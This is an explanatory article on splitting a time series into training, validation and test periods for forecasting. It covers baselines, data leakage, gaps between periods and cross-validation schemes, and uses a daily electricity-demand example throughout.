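# Choosing training, validation and test periods for time-series forecasting models

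## What the three periods are for

Time-series forecasting means predicting future values of a quantity from its time series, a list of past measurements in time order. Examples include a shop's daily sales, a river's monthly flow and a region's daily electricity use. A forecasting model is a formula with adjustable numbers. The builder must set those numbers, choose between versions of the formula, and estimate how large the final model's errors are likely to be. Forecasters usually use a separate part of the time series for each task: a training period for setting the numbers, a validation period for choosing between versions, and a test period for measuring the errors. Much of the difficulty arises because these periods cover different dates.

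### Forecasts, errors and the baseline to beat

*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines the forecast origin as the last known data point, from which the forecasting begins. The horizon is how far past the origin the forecast is for. If the last known data point is today's demand and the forecast is for the same day next week, the horizon is seven days.

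The most common inputs are lagged values, or earlier values of the same series. In daily data, lag 1 is the value one day before and lag 7 is the value a week before. To fit a model on lags, the analyst slides a window along the series and turns each position into one row of a table, with consecutive values as inputs and a later value as the target. A single series yields hundreds of rows, though neighbouring rows share most of their values.

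The error of a forecast is the actual value minus the predicted one. Forecasters average either the squares of the errors or their absolute values, and the choice can change which model looks better. Suppose one model misses by 4 gigawatt-hours on each of two days, while another is exact on the first day and misses by 8 on the second. The mean absolute error is 4 for both, but the mean squared error is 16 for the first model and 32 for the second, because squaring gives large errors more weight. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that score every model by absolute error when the authors fitted their own model to minimise it but fitted the rival models to minimise squared error.

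An error of 16 means little without something to compare it with. For a series with a repeating pattern the usual comparison is the seasonal naive forecast: repeat the value from one season ago. The forecast for next Wednesday is last Wednesday's demand. When the horizon is longer than a season, the rule goes back to the latest matching day that is already known. With T for the forecast origin, h for the horizon and m for the length of the season, a formula in lecture slides from the University of New Mexico amounts to this:

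forecast for day T + h = value on day T + h − m × (h/m, rounded up)

For a weekly season (m = 7) and a forecast ten days ahead (h = 10), h/m rounds up to 2, so the forecast is the value from day T − 4, which falls on the same weekday as the day being forecast.

Simple rules like this are harder to beat than they look. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, cites Morlidge's 2014 finding that half of the forecasts across several businesses did no better than repeating the last observed value. A new method can look very good against an inadequate benchmark, and Hewamalage and colleagues regularly come across machine-learning papers, some of them prize-winning, that use such benchmarks, for example non-seasonal models for long-range forecasts of seasonal series.

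Daily electricity demand has a weekly and a yearly season, and a baseline forecast can repeat either. *Low-hanging fruit* recommends repeating the stronger one, averaging both, or taking the same weekday from about the same time last year, for example by going back 364 days (exactly 52 weeks). Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, which introduced Facebook's forecasting tool Prophet, tried the weekly rule on the daily number of events people created on Facebook. It caught the weekly cycle but missed the yearly one and overreacted to the dip at the end of the year. The weekly rule is still a sensible first baseline for demand forecasts of up to 28 days. The 364-day rule is worth including too, since four weeks in April or October is long enough for a region to turn its heating off or on.

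### A running example

Take a region's total electricity demand for each day from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2025, which makes 1,461 values. Each forecast starts from an origin T and covers the next 28 days. The model is linear, meaning that it multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds up the results. For the day h days past the origin:

forecast = b + sum over j = 1 to K of [ a_j cos(2πj(T + h)/365.25) + c_j sin(2πj(T + h)/365.25) ] + w_0 y(T) + w_1 y(T − 1) + … + w_13 y(T − 13)

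The sum in the middle models the yearly pattern. Wave j completes j cycles a year, and combining a sine and a cosine of the same frequency allows the peak to fall on any date. The terms in y are the demand on the last fourteen known days. Each of the 28 horizons has its own coefficients, so for a given horizon the most recent day that matches the target's weekday always has the same position among the fourteen, and its coefficient captures the weekly pattern.

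Temperature is left out on purpose. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in OTexts' *Complex seasonality*, include it in a model of half-hourly demand in the Australian state of Victoria, but point out that forecasting with the model then requires future temperatures. Next month's temperatures are unknown, while next month's sine waves can be computed now. Weather forecasts help for about a week. Beyond that, the yearly waves have to stand in for the normal weather at that time of year.

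Fitting determines the coefficients a, b, c and w. Two other numbers, called hyperparameters, must be set before fitting starts. K is the number of wave pairs, and lambda is the strength of the ridge penalty. This penalty grows with the squared size of the coefficients, and the fitting procedure balances it against the squared errors.

Raising K, the number of sine-cosine pairs, gives the yearly curve more bends, or makes it more "wiggly", as OTexts' *Dynamic harmonic regression* puts it. With K = 1 there is one hump and one trough. With K = 3 the shortest wave lasts about four months, short enough for separate winter and summer peaks, and with K = 10 it lasts about five weeks. With K = 50 it lasts about a week, so the curve can fit a cold spell in February 2023 and then repeat some of it every February afterwards. Taylor and Letham found that ten pairs work well for most problems, though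 with only one year of data their model slightly overfitted the yearly pattern by including some of that year's one-off variation.

Raising lambda pulls the coefficients towards zero, so the yearly swing gets shallower and last week's demand counts for less. At a very high lambda, the forecast is close to a flat line at the training-period average. Lowering K also simplifies the forecast, but it removes the fast waves and leaves the slow ones at full height, whereas raising lambda weakens both, along with the effect of recent values. K = 50 with a high lambda therefore gives something closer to a damped wiggly curve than to a smooth one.

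### Fit, choose, measure

In the simplest arrangement, 2022 and 2023 are the training period, 2024 is the validation period and 2025 is the test period. The analyst lists candidate pairs of K and lambda. For each pair, the analyst fits the coefficients on 2022 and 2023, makes forecasts from origins in 2024, and records the mean squared error. This score excludes the penalty because the penalty is used for fitting and doesn't measure forecast error. The analyst chooses the pair with the lowest error in 2024, then runs the chosen model and the seasonal naive forecast once on 2025 and reports both errors.

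Thomas (2017) writes in *How (and why) to create a good validation set* that the validation and test data must be representative of the data the model will be used on. A random sample of days from a time series doesn't meet this requirement, because a missing Tuesday is easy to estimate from the Monday and Wednesday around it, while a real forecast for Tuesday has to be made before Wednesday's data exist.

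Holding out two periods leaves less history for training, but the training period cannot also be used to choose K and lambda, because the largest K on the list and a lambda of zero would win every time. Setting the extra coefficients to zero turns the K = 10 model into the K = 3 model, so the larger model's best fit to the training data cannot be worse. It will almost always be slightly better, even if the extra waves match only noise. Similarly, a lambda of zero gives the closest fit because any penalty holds the coefficients away from it.

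Iain Murray and Arno Onken show the effect with polynomials in their 2019 University of Edinburgh lecture notes, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*. The training error kept falling as they raised the polynomial's degree. The error on held-out points was lowest at degree five, though it was similar for degrees between four and seven, and the degree-nine curve was clearly fitting noise.

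For a linear model with d freely fitted coefficients, N rows of data and independent noise of variance σ², the training error is on average 2dσ²/N lower than the error on fresh outcomes at the same inputs (University of Toronto lecture slides, 2005). Two years of daily demand give about 700 usable rows, so the gap is 6% of the noise variance with K = 3 (21 coefficients) and 33% with K = 50 (115 coefficients). The real gap can be wider because demand breaks the formula's assumptions. A cold week pushes seven errors in the same direction, and the inputs of 2025 are not those of 2022.

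The formula can also be used to avoid needing a validation period, by adding the missing amount back to the training error and choosing on the corrected figure. Several standard criteria do roughly that, and Hyndman and Athanasopoulos use one of them, the AICc, to pick five wave pairs for monthly spending in Australian cafes and restaurants. However, they warn that it tends to select too many terms for long seasonal periods, where they set the number by judgement instead. Taylor and Letham also avoid a validation search for the smoothing strength in Prophet. They ship default values because they doubt that a typical business series is long enough to support a search. A search is feasible with four years of daily data, but their doubt is still fair, since 2024 contains only one winter.

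The validation period also can't double as the test period, because choosing the setting with the lowest error biases that error downward. Lecture slides from Georgia Tech illustrate this with two equally good settings. Suppose the measured error of each is as likely to fall below its true error as above it, independently of the other. The analyst keeps the setting with the lower measured error. That error is too high only if both are, which happens a quarter of the time, so it is too low the other three quarters of the time. With ten such settings, it is too low 99.9% of the time. Real candidates share the same 2024 weather, so their errors rise and fall together and the bias is smaller, but the winner still looks better than it is because its score partly reflects a lucky match with that year.

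A test period loses its value in the same way once its results influence a choice. If an analyst tries several values of lambda on the test data and keeps the best, the analyst has fitted lambda to the test set, as Murray and Onken put it in the University of Edinburgh notes. Chatfield's 2000 list of unfair ways to "improve" forecasts, reproduced in *Forecasting and Model Evaluation*, includes this practice. It also includes fitting the model on all the data, test data included, and giving the model the true future values of its inputs, such as giving a demand model the temperatures actually recorded in 2025. This last practice is a form of leakage, the use of information that nobody would have had at the forecast origin.

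Few people overfit to a test set deliberately. Murray and Onken describe a contestant on Kaggle, a site for prediction competitions, who knew about overfitting but still did it by making small adjustments while watching a public leaderboard. The contestant reached second place, but when the organisers re-ranked the entries on a second test set, the entry fell below one of the publicly available baselines.

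### When the periods differ

All of this assumes that a good setting for 2024 is also a good setting for 2025. Test error is a fair estimate of future error if the test data and future data come from the same distribution, which Murray and Onken call "a big assumption, that's usually wrong".

The assumption would be safe if the series were stationary. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* defines a stationary series as one whose mean, variance and correlations between neighbouring values stay constant over time. Hewamalage and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the joint distribution of the values in a window of any length stays the same as the window slides along the series. Electricity demand meets neither definition, because January differs from May. This is mostly harmless because the yearly waves describe the seasonal pattern, although they repeat the same curve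 every year. Problems arise when one period differs from another in a way that the waves and the recent values do not capture. The general name for such a difference is distribution shift.

The mean of a series can change between the training and test periods. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* (Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of electricity consumption, which often rises over the years. If demand in the running example grows by 2% a year, a curve fitted to 2022 and 2023 will be too low in 2025. The model then has to make up the difference through its terms for recent values, which a high lambda weakens.

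Rescaling the data can correct part of this. Berthelier and colleagues trained a neural network on electricity data to predict 24 values from the previous 168, and tested it on new dates and new customers. When they rescaled all the data by one overall mean and spread, the mean squared error was 23.55. When they rescaled each input window by its own mean and spread, then reversed the rescaling on the forecast, the error fell to 0.93. Some of that gain came from the new customers, so it doesn't measure the effect of change over time alone. On road-traffic data, the same method made the forecasts worse.

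The variance can also change over time. Seasonal variability follows a trend along with the mean in a record of Australian monthly electricity production, an opening example in the University of Southampton's *Forecasting*. A model with seasonal swings of fixed size cannot fit that pattern. The size of the errors changes too, so the mean squared error from a calm validation year is a poor guide to the error in a volatile test year, even if the model is equally good in both.

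The third possibility is that the relation between inputs and outcome changes. In the Victorian data from 2012 to 2014, demand rises on cold days because of heating and on hot days because of cooling, with the turning point at about 18 degrees in the model that Hyndman and Athanasopoulos fit. If many households in the example region replace gas boilers with electric heat pumps between 2023 and 2025, they will use more electricity on a freezing day in 2025 than on an equally cold day in 2022. The right height for the winter wave will have changed even though the temperatures have not, and the 2022 and 2023 data don't show the new height. Berthelier and colleagues show a related case from a single electricity customer, in which similar stretches of recent consumption lead to different futures. Rescaling each window did not solve this. They argue that it may even do harm, because it removes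 the level and spread, which would sometimes have distinguished the two cases.

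## Where to cut the timeline, and how the future leaks into the past

The dates of the three periods depend on how far ahead the forecasts must reach, how often they are issued, and how soon new figures arrive. The running example assumes that each day's demand is known as soon as the day ends. If the figure arrives two days later, a forecast issued at the end of 10 March has its origin on 8 March, and it must reach 30 days past that origin to cover the 28 days after the 10th. Testing the model at horizons of 1 to 28 days would then measure its performance on an easier task than the real one.

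After settling the forecast horizon, the analyst divides the series by working backwards from its end. The last block is the test period, the block before it is the validation period, and everything earlier is the training period. This order matches real use, where a model is always trained on data from before the days it forecasts.

### How long each block should be

A test period has to be at least as long as the forecast horizon, or the longest forecasts can't be scored. In practice, that minimum is far too short. If the horizon is 28 days, a 28-day test period has room for only one complete forecast, which gives one error for each step ahead. Hewamalage and colleagues add that errors from a single forecast origin may reflect whatever was special about those weeks, such as Christmas sales.

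Stanford's course chapter *Backtesting and Time Series Validation* shows how much the choice of test month can matter. It fits a linear regression to daily air-quality readings from Los Angeles and tests it month by month through 2023, refitting each time on all earlier data. The mean absolute error was 6.8 index points in March and 27.6 in July, so an analyst who tested only on March would have expected errors about a quarter the size of July's.

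Using a full seasonal cycle avoids this. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (Khan, Bakht and colleagues, 2026) tested its forecasts for a solar plant in Porto on the twelve months from July 2015 to June 2016, so that the test included every season. For the same reason, the running example uses one full year for validation and another for testing.

Cutting by percentage can undo this without anyone noticing. A 60/20/20 split of the same 1,461 days would run the test period from 15 March to 31 December 2025, leaving out January and February. The analyst would then choose K and lambda on a period that includes most of a winter but test the model on one that doesn't.

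The number of origins can also overstate how much evidence an evaluation provides. Daily forecasts in 2024 have 339 possible origins, but neighbouring forecasts share 27 of their 28 target days, and only 13 non-overlapping 28-day windows fit into the year. If the operator will issue forecasts only once a week, scoring the 49 weekly origins loses much less information than the drop from 339 suggests. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) repeats its evaluation on three overlapping stretches of each series, so it interprets the spread of the results as sensitivity to the period, not as sampling uncertainty.

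In the running example, setting aside two full years for evaluation leaves only two years to fit the yearly curve, which is tight but workable. This layout would be impossible with only two years of data in total.

### Which overlaps do harm

The three periods can't be kept completely separate, and they don't need to be. The first validation forecast has its origin on 31 December 2023 and uses demand from 18 to 31 December as inputs. Those days belong to the training period, but a real forecaster would also have had the figures. Likewise, a forecast from 30 June 2025 may use demand from the previous two weeks, even though the analyst has already used those days to score earlier test forecasts.

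No training target may fall inside a validation or test target window. For example, a training row with its origin on 20 December 2023 has 28 targets, which run to 17 January 2024. The last 17 fall on days for which the analyst will score validation forecasts, so training on this row would adjust the model's coefficients to match values reserved for validation.

This rule determines the gap. Let E be the last day of the training period and H the longest horizon. A row with origin T has targets on days T + 1 to T + H, and all of them fall inside the training period only if

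T + H ≤ E, or equivalently T ≤ E − H

The first validation forecast can have its origin on day E itself, because its first target is day E + 1. The H − 1 origins in between, from E − H + 1 to E − 1, belong to neither period. The same reasoning applies at the boundary between validation and test. With H = 28, the running example looks like this:

| Period | First origin | Last origin | Days forecast | Origins |
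|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 14 Jan 2022 | 3 Dec 2023 | 15 Jan 2022 to 31 Dec 2023 | 689 |
| Validation | 31 Dec 2023 | 3 Dec 2024 | 1 Jan to 31 Dec 2024 | 339 |
| Test | 31 Dec 2024 | 3 Dec 2025 | 1 Jan to 31 Dec 2025 | 338 |

*HopFormer* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a forecasting method built on a pretrained neural network, restricts its training rows in the same way. It includes an origin only if its inputs and all its targets lie inside the training region.

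The gap removes rows, but demand in late December 2023 still serves as a target for rows with earlier origins. The running example could keep some of the dropped rows, because each horizon has its own coefficients. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* assigns each row to a period by the date of its target, and under that rule the one-day-ahead coefficients could use origins up to 30 December. A common cut-off for all horizons removes 27 of the 716 rows they could use, but it is easier to check.

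Leaving those 27 rows in for every horizon wouldn't do much harm here either, because their targets extend only into January 2024. It would do more harm if the validation period were only a month or two long.

Financial modellers call the removal of overlapping rows purging, and some add a further margin, called an embargo. *bioLeak* (2026), which presents a software package for detecting leakage, says that some settings need extra separation. One is a delay between fitting a model and using it. If the operator takes six weeks to approve a new model, the first scored forecast should have its origin six weeks after the last training target. Another is when some training data come from after the validation period, because the first rows after that period use validation days as inputs. The margin must then also cover the input window, which is 14 days here.

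A third reason to leave a gap is that a mathematical guarantee may depend on it. Zhang and colleagues prove an error bound for a version of their method that leaves buffers between its fitting stages, because the proof relies on dependence fading between distant parts of the series. Their experiments use a different version. Without such a reason, a wider gap tends to make the validation score too pessimistic, because it withholds recent data that the model would have when deployed.

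### Shuffled windows

The boundary rule does not help if the analyst assigns rows to periods at random, because windows from one series overlap. If each window covers L time steps and starts s steps after the previous one, neighbouring windows share (L − s)/L of their values. In the running example, each row covers 42 days, 14 of inputs and 28 of targets, and starts one day after the previous row, so neighbouring rows share 41 days, or 98%. A random split therefore puts near-copies of most validation rows into the training data.

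*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measured how much overlap between windows of sensor readings raises a classifier's score under a random split. The study compared pairs of runs that differed only in the spacing of their windows. Starting a new window every 20 readings instead of every 2 lowered the score by a median of 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, and starting one every 100 readings lowered it by 0.256. Reduced overlap explains only part of the drop, because wider spacing also leaves fewer windows for training.

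The choice of split had a much larger effect in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026), which predicted the fuel use of a Canadian icebreaker from 3.88 million records taken at one-second intervals. The main score was R², the share of the variance that a model explains, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average. Two models built from decision trees scored 0.99 and 0.98 on a random split but −0.36 and −0.10 on a chronological split of the same records. Ridge regression and the other penalised linear models scored higher on the chronological split than on the random one, so an analyst who trusted the random split would have picked the wrong kind of model.

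Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The records run only from August 2024 to June 2025, so the last block may contain conditions missing from the training data. Also, one of the two tree models, a random forest, cannot predict values outside the range of its training outcomes.

The effects are much smaller with slower data and simpler models. In 2026 Khan and colleagues evaluated one tree-based model of hourly solar output in four ways. One was shuffled ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the rows randomly into ten parts and scores each with a model fitted on the other nine. It gave an error of 11.02% of the plant's capacity, while the three schemes that account for time order gave 11.61% to 11.69%. When the model used only weather inputs, all four errors were within 0.25 percentage points of each other.

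Stanford's linear air-quality model had a mean absolute error of 15.4 on a random split and 16.4 on a chronological one, but its R² was slightly better on the chronological split (0.686 against 0.664). The two splits used different test days, so neither difference isolates the effect of leakage.

A daily ridge model with K = 3 would probably look only slightly too good on shuffled days. The greater risk is choosing the wrong K and lambda. If a shuffled split holds out one day of the February 2023 cold spell, the training days around it pull a K = 50 curve towards the correct value for that day. This lowers the validation error but doesn't help forecast 2025, so shuffled validation would favour too large a K and too low a lambda.

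The usual fix is to cut the raw series into blocks before building any windows. *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning* (2026) does this with machine-fault data, so that no window spans two blocks. Forecasting doesn't need such a strict rule. If the windows for 2024 could contain only 2024 data, the first possible forecast origin would be 14 January, and the analyst could never score forecasts for the first two weeks of the year, which are often among the coldest.

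Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, tested whether it matters if the windows are built before or after the split. They trained a small recurrent neural network (an LSTM) on 1,462 daily temperatures and ran each set-up ten times. With a single chronological 80/20 cut and one-day-ahead forecasts, the root mean squared error was 1.657 when they built the windows first and 1.660 when they split first, a difference of 0.16%. A small difference is expected because the windows that cross the boundary use only past values as inputs.

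With ten consecutive folds, building the windows first lowered the error by 3.7% at one day ahead, 19.3% at two days and 20.5% at three. Ten folds create more boundaries, and the training rows just after a held-out fold contain its days as inputs. But only about ten rows per fold do so, out of some 1,300, which seems too few to explain a 20% effect. The two-day result was also unstable, with a standard deviation of 0.47 across the clean runs, against 0.01 for the leaky ones. The 20% figure comes from one temperature series and one network, so it may not be typical.

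### Scaling, filling gaps and summarising

A correct split can still leak if the analyst prepared the data before splitting. Many programs subtract the mean of the series before fitting. Suppose demand grows by 2% a year and the analyst takes the mean over all four years, which is about 2% higher than the mean of 2022 and 2023. If the program then leaves out the constant b, as is common once the data are centred, a ridge model with a very high lambda forecasts roughly that four-year mean. Its forecasts for 2024 are on average about 1% too low, whereas without the leak they would be about 3% too low. The leak helps high-lambda settings most, so it can bias the grid search towards them.

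The fix is to calculate the mean and spread from the training period and apply them unchanged to the later periods, as *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* does. Some later values will fall outside the range of the training data, but that happens in real use too.

Filling gaps can also leak future data. If a meter fails over a weekend, drawing a straight line from Friday to Monday puts part of Monday's demand into Saturday's figure. Carrying Friday's value forward avoids this, although for electricity the previous weekend's values would be a better guess. Khan and colleagues leave missing targets missing, because a filled target rewards a model for reproducing the filling rule. Smoothing can cause the same problem: a seven-day average centred on 10 March includes 11 to 13 March, whereas an average of the seven days ending on 10 March is safe.

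Features that summarise a whole series can also leak the future. Hewamalage and colleagues give the examples of tsfeatures and catch22, two standard collections of summary statistics that some forecasters feed to their models. The same can happen with a simpler feature, such as the average demand for each calendar date. If the analyst computes it over 2022 to 2025, one of the four values averaged for 10 February is the demand on 10 February 2025, which the model is supposed to forecast. The analyst should compute such features from the training period alone, or recompute them for each input window, which can be slow.

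### Decomposing the series

The most dramatic preprocessing leak involves decomposition, which splits a series into components, from slow movements to rapid fluctuations. A common design is to forecast each component separately and add up the results. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) cites 15 studies to support its statement that many published works decompose the entire data set before dividing it into training and test data.

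A day's components depend on later days. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) proves this for one popular method, the empirical wavelet transform. Each component is a weighted sum of the values around a given day, and values equally far before and after that day get the same weight. Some of those weights are not zero, so the components for a test day contain information from after it.

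Safari, Price and Chung (2020), in *Analysis of Empirical Mode Decomposition-based Load and Renewable Time Series Forecasting*, measured the consequences by forecasting hourly electricity demand in Saskatchewan one hour ahead, using about a year of data. They combined a related method, empirical mode decomposition, with two kinds of forecasting model and tested on the last fifth of the data. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual demand.

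| Treatment of the series | Neural network | Support vector model |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposed whole, then split | 0.58% | 0.68% |
| Decomposed again as each hour arrived | 3.21% | 2.77% |
| Not decomposed | 1.18% | 1.12% |

Decomposing the whole series, including the test period, appeared to cut the error by 40% or more. In a simulation of real use, the same technique made the error about two and a half times as large as with no decomposition. The method relies on the peaks and troughs on both sides of each point, but at the latest hour the ones that follow haven't happened yet and must be estimated. The ranking was the same for wind power forecasts.

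Splitting the data before decomposing it does not remove all the leakage. In *VMDNet*, which presents a neural network for forecasting electricity demand, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out that decomposing the whole training set or the whole test set still puts later values into each window's inputs. They decompose each input window separately, using only the 336 hours before the forecast. On Polish demand data with forecasts up to 336 hours ahead, removing the decomposition raised the mean squared error by 7.8%. So decomposition can help modestly without leakage, at least with this method and network. An earlier study of electricity demand, *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning* (2021), also decomposed only a rolling window of past values.

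The sine and cosine waves in the running example don't have this problem. Their values depend only on the date, and the training data alone determine their heights.

### Figures that arrive late, change later or come from elsewhere

Some inputs only become available after the date they are labelled with. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses summary statistics for the whole current day. Nobody can run it before midnight, so if the people who need the forecast work from nine to five, they only get it on the day it predicts. The analyst should record both the day each input describes and when it becomes available, and lengthen the forecast horizon where necessary.

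The ship study measured how much accuracy a model loses when it uses only inputs available before departure. Speed through the water is a better guide to fuel use than speed over the ground, but a planner can specify only speed over the ground in advance. When Chittamuru and colleagues switched to speed over the ground, the share of predictions within 15% of the true value fell from 89–90% to 83%, which is the relevant figure for planning a voyage.

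Timestamps can hide the same error. If a table stamps each day's total demand with the start of that day, a program that matches records by timestamp can give the model a total that wasn't complete until 24 hours later. Misaligned timestamps can also make a model look worse than it is. Khan and colleagues found that their power readings were averages over the past hour, while the weather model's sunlight values applied to a single moment. Averaging the sunlight values at the start and end of each hour raised their correlation with power from 0.889 to 0.912.

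Revised figures are harder to spot. Suppose the grid operator publishes a preliminary total each day and corrects it a month later, when the remaining meter readings come in. A file downloaded in 2026 contains only corrected totals for 2025. The model's fourteen recent values would therefore all be corrected in testing but preliminary in use. The best fix is to save the data as they stood on each day and build the inputs from those copies. If nobody saved any, the analyst can restrict the inputs to figures old enough to be final, though this leaves out the most recent weeks.

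When one model learns from several related series, one series can leak information about another's future. Suppose the training data for the example region stop at the end of 2023, but those for a neighbouring region run to June 2024. A cold spell in January 2024 would have raised demand in both, so the model's coefficients would already reflect part of the validation period. Cutting every series on the same calendar date prevents this. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, series in real applications are usually aligned in time, but those in the M3 and M4 forecasting competitions were not.

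### How common leakage is

*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collects 20 papers that reported errors in the use of machine learning across 17 fields, from medicine to computer security. Leakage appeared in every field, and the errors affected 329 studies. The survey can't show what share of all studies leak, because it covers only fields in which someone had already found errors. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, since most of the 20 papers checked only the text of the studies, not the code or data. Most of the fields have little to do with time series, but the survey's list of leakage types includes training on data from after the test period and preprocessing the training and test data together.

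Kapoor and Narayanan also reran studies that predict civil wars, where complex models had seemed far better than decades-old logistic regression. In one study, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and two others had reused a data set filled in that way. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression. No reader could have found these errors from the text of the papers, which is a good reason to publish the code that splits and prepares the data along with the dates of the periods.

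## One validation period or many

The layout so far uses one year, 2024, to compare the candidates. If that winter was unusually mild, the chosen K and lambda may suit mild winters and do worse in 2025. The analyst can reduce this risk by splitting the history before 2025 into training and validation data in several ways, fitting each candidate once per split and averaging its validation errors. Researchers disagree about how to make the splits, especially about whether a model may train on data from after the days it predicts.

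### Seven ways to split one history

Rows 1 to N of the data table run in time order, exclude the final test period, and form ten equal blocks, B(1) to B(10). The table below defines each scheme by its training and validation rows, using the sizes from a large comparison in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021). In the pictures, ■ marks a training block, □ a validation block and · an unused block.

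| Scheme | Training rows | Validation rows | One of the splits | Fits per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout | B(1) to B(7) | B(8) to B(10) | ■■■■■■■□□□ | 1 |
| Repeated holdout | the 0.6N rows up to a random row a | the 0.1N rows after a | ··■■■■■■□· | 10 |
| Rolling origin, expanding window | B(1) to B(i) | B(i + 1) | ■■■■■□···· | 9 |
| Rolling origin, sliding window | B(i) | B(i + 1) | ····■□···· | 9 |
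| Shuffled k-fold | all other rows | a random tenth of the rows | ■ and □ mixed throughout | 10 |
| Blocked k-fold | all other blocks | B(i) | ■■■■■□■■■■ | 10 |
| Blocked k-fold with a gap (hv-block) | all rows more than h rows away from B(i) | B(i) | as above, minus a strip on each side of □ | 10 |

Holdout needs the least computation. A grid of ten values of K and ten of lambda has 100 candidates, which require 100 fits with a holdout and 1,000 with ten folds. Each ridge regression fit takes a fraction of a second, so any scheme in the table is practical for the running example, but some may be too slow for a neural network that trains for hours. When Cerqueira and colleagues timed the schemes, holdout was the fastest and shuffled k-fold the slowest, since each of its ten fits uses 90% of the rows.

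The earlier sections use a holdout, even though the forecast origin moves through 339 days of 2024. The coefficients stay as they were at the end of 2023, and only the fourteen recent values change. Hewamalage and colleagues call this updating the model, and recalibrating when the analyst also refits the coefficients as new data arrive. Refitting at every origin in 2024 would take 339 fits per candidate, or 33,900 for the whole grid. The rolling-origin schemes in the table recalibrate once per block instead.

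Rolling-origin schemes keep the data in time order, but this leaves less data for training. If the years 2022 to 2024 are split into ten blocks, each block lasts about 110 days, so the first model in the expanding scheme would have to learn the yearly waves from less than four months of data. Cerqueira and colleagues also tried a trimmed version that leaves out the first 40% of the splits. The sliding window trains on this little data in every split, because it drops each block as soon as it moves on. That can help if old data are misleading, and a wider window would leave more data for training.

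Repeated holdout repeatedly picks a random origin, trains on the 60% of rows just before it and validates on the 10% just after it. The origin must therefore fall at least 60% of the way through the series, so all the validation rows come from the last 40%, and many of them are used more than once.

K-fold cross-validation makes the fullest use of the data, because every row is used once for validation and every fit trains on nine tenths of the rows, but most fits train on data from after the validation rows. The hv-block version leaves a gap on each side of the held-out block to remove training rows that overlap with it. With ten blocks in 2022 to 2024, the running example would lose 27 rows before a typical held-out block and 41 after it, where the gap must also cover the input window. Excluding these rows and the held-out block leaves about 880 of the 1,055 rows for training.

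A gap removes far more training rows when the folds are shuffled, because the validation rows are scattered throughout the series. Each row of the running example covers 42 days, so it overlaps with 41 rows on either side. A training row can be kept only if none of those 82 neighbours is in the validation fold. The probability of that is about 0.9^82, or 0.02%, so almost no training rows would be left. Some of the studies below include shuffled folds with a gap, called modified cross-validation, but with much shorter windows.

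### Why k-fold can work on a time series

*A note on the validity of cross-validation* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) makes the best argument for ignoring time order. It argues that standard k-fold is valid for purely autoregressive models, whose only inputs are past values of the series, as long as the model's errors are uncorrelated.

To see why, write the actual value in row i as μ_i + ε_i, where μ_i is the part that the past determines and ε_i is the unpredictable rest. Let m_i be the prediction of a model fitted without row i. Its squared error is

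(μ_i + ε_i − m_i)² = ε_i² + 2ε_i(μ_i − m_i) + (μ_i − m_i)²

The first term is the same for every candidate. The last is the squared distance between the model and the best possible forecast, which is what the analyst wants to compare. K-fold therefore ranks the candidates correctly on average if the middle term averages to zero.

The middle term does not average to zero when the model has learned something about ε_i from the other rows. Suppose the model lacks a lag that it needs, so its errors on neighbouring days are correlated. If a shuffled fold holds out Wednesday, Tuesday and Thursday stay in the training data. A flexible model partly fits the errors on those two days, which also moves its prediction for Wednesday towards Wednesday's error. The prediction m_i then moves with ε_i, the middle term turns negative, and the score looks too good. If the errors were uncorrelated, fitting Tuesday's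 error would not improve the prediction for Wednesday.

Time order hardly matters for such a model because each row contains all the inputs needed for its prediction. Hewamalage and colleagues say that filling in a missing value in the middle of the series is then no different from predicting a future one.

A model can also meet this condition with more lags than it needs. If seven lags are enough, a model with fourteen still satisfies it, because it contains the seven-lag model as a special case. K-fold can then show how much the extra lags make the model overfit. In experiments by Bergmeir and colleagues, k-fold compared favourably with both out-of-sample evaluation and versions of cross-validation that remove dependent rows.

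However, Lusompa (2025) shows in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* that uncorrelated errors are not enough to make the middle term zero. In the simplest autoregression, each value is a multiple of the previous one plus noise. Leaving out row i removes y_i as a target, but y_i is also the input of row i + 1, which stays in the training data. The fitted coefficient therefore still depends on ε_i, and so does the prediction for row i. The last row of the series is the only exception, because no later row uses its value.

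The resulting bias can differ between candidates, so it could change which one scores best. It disappears as the series grows, because the coefficients converge and a single value hardly affects them. Lusompa proves that the bias exists but doesn't estimate its size. With around a thousand rows and a few dozen coefficients, it is probably small compared with the problems below, but it means k-fold is only approximately valid even in its best case.

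Lusompa's objection wouldn't apply to inputs that are unrelated to the errors at any date, such as the sine and cosine waves. But dropping the lags to remove the bias wouldn't be worthwhile, because a model with only the waves can't adjust its forecasts during a cold week. Its errors would be strongly correlated from day to day, so it would fail the original condition.

### Checking the errors for leftover patterns

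The usual check for correlated errors is the Ljung-Box test, and Hewamalage and colleagues recommend applying it to the errors on held-out rows. Put those errors back into time order and calculate r_l, the correlation between errors l steps apart, for l from 1 to some maximum L. With n errors, the test statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) × sum over l = 1 to L of r_l² / (n − l)

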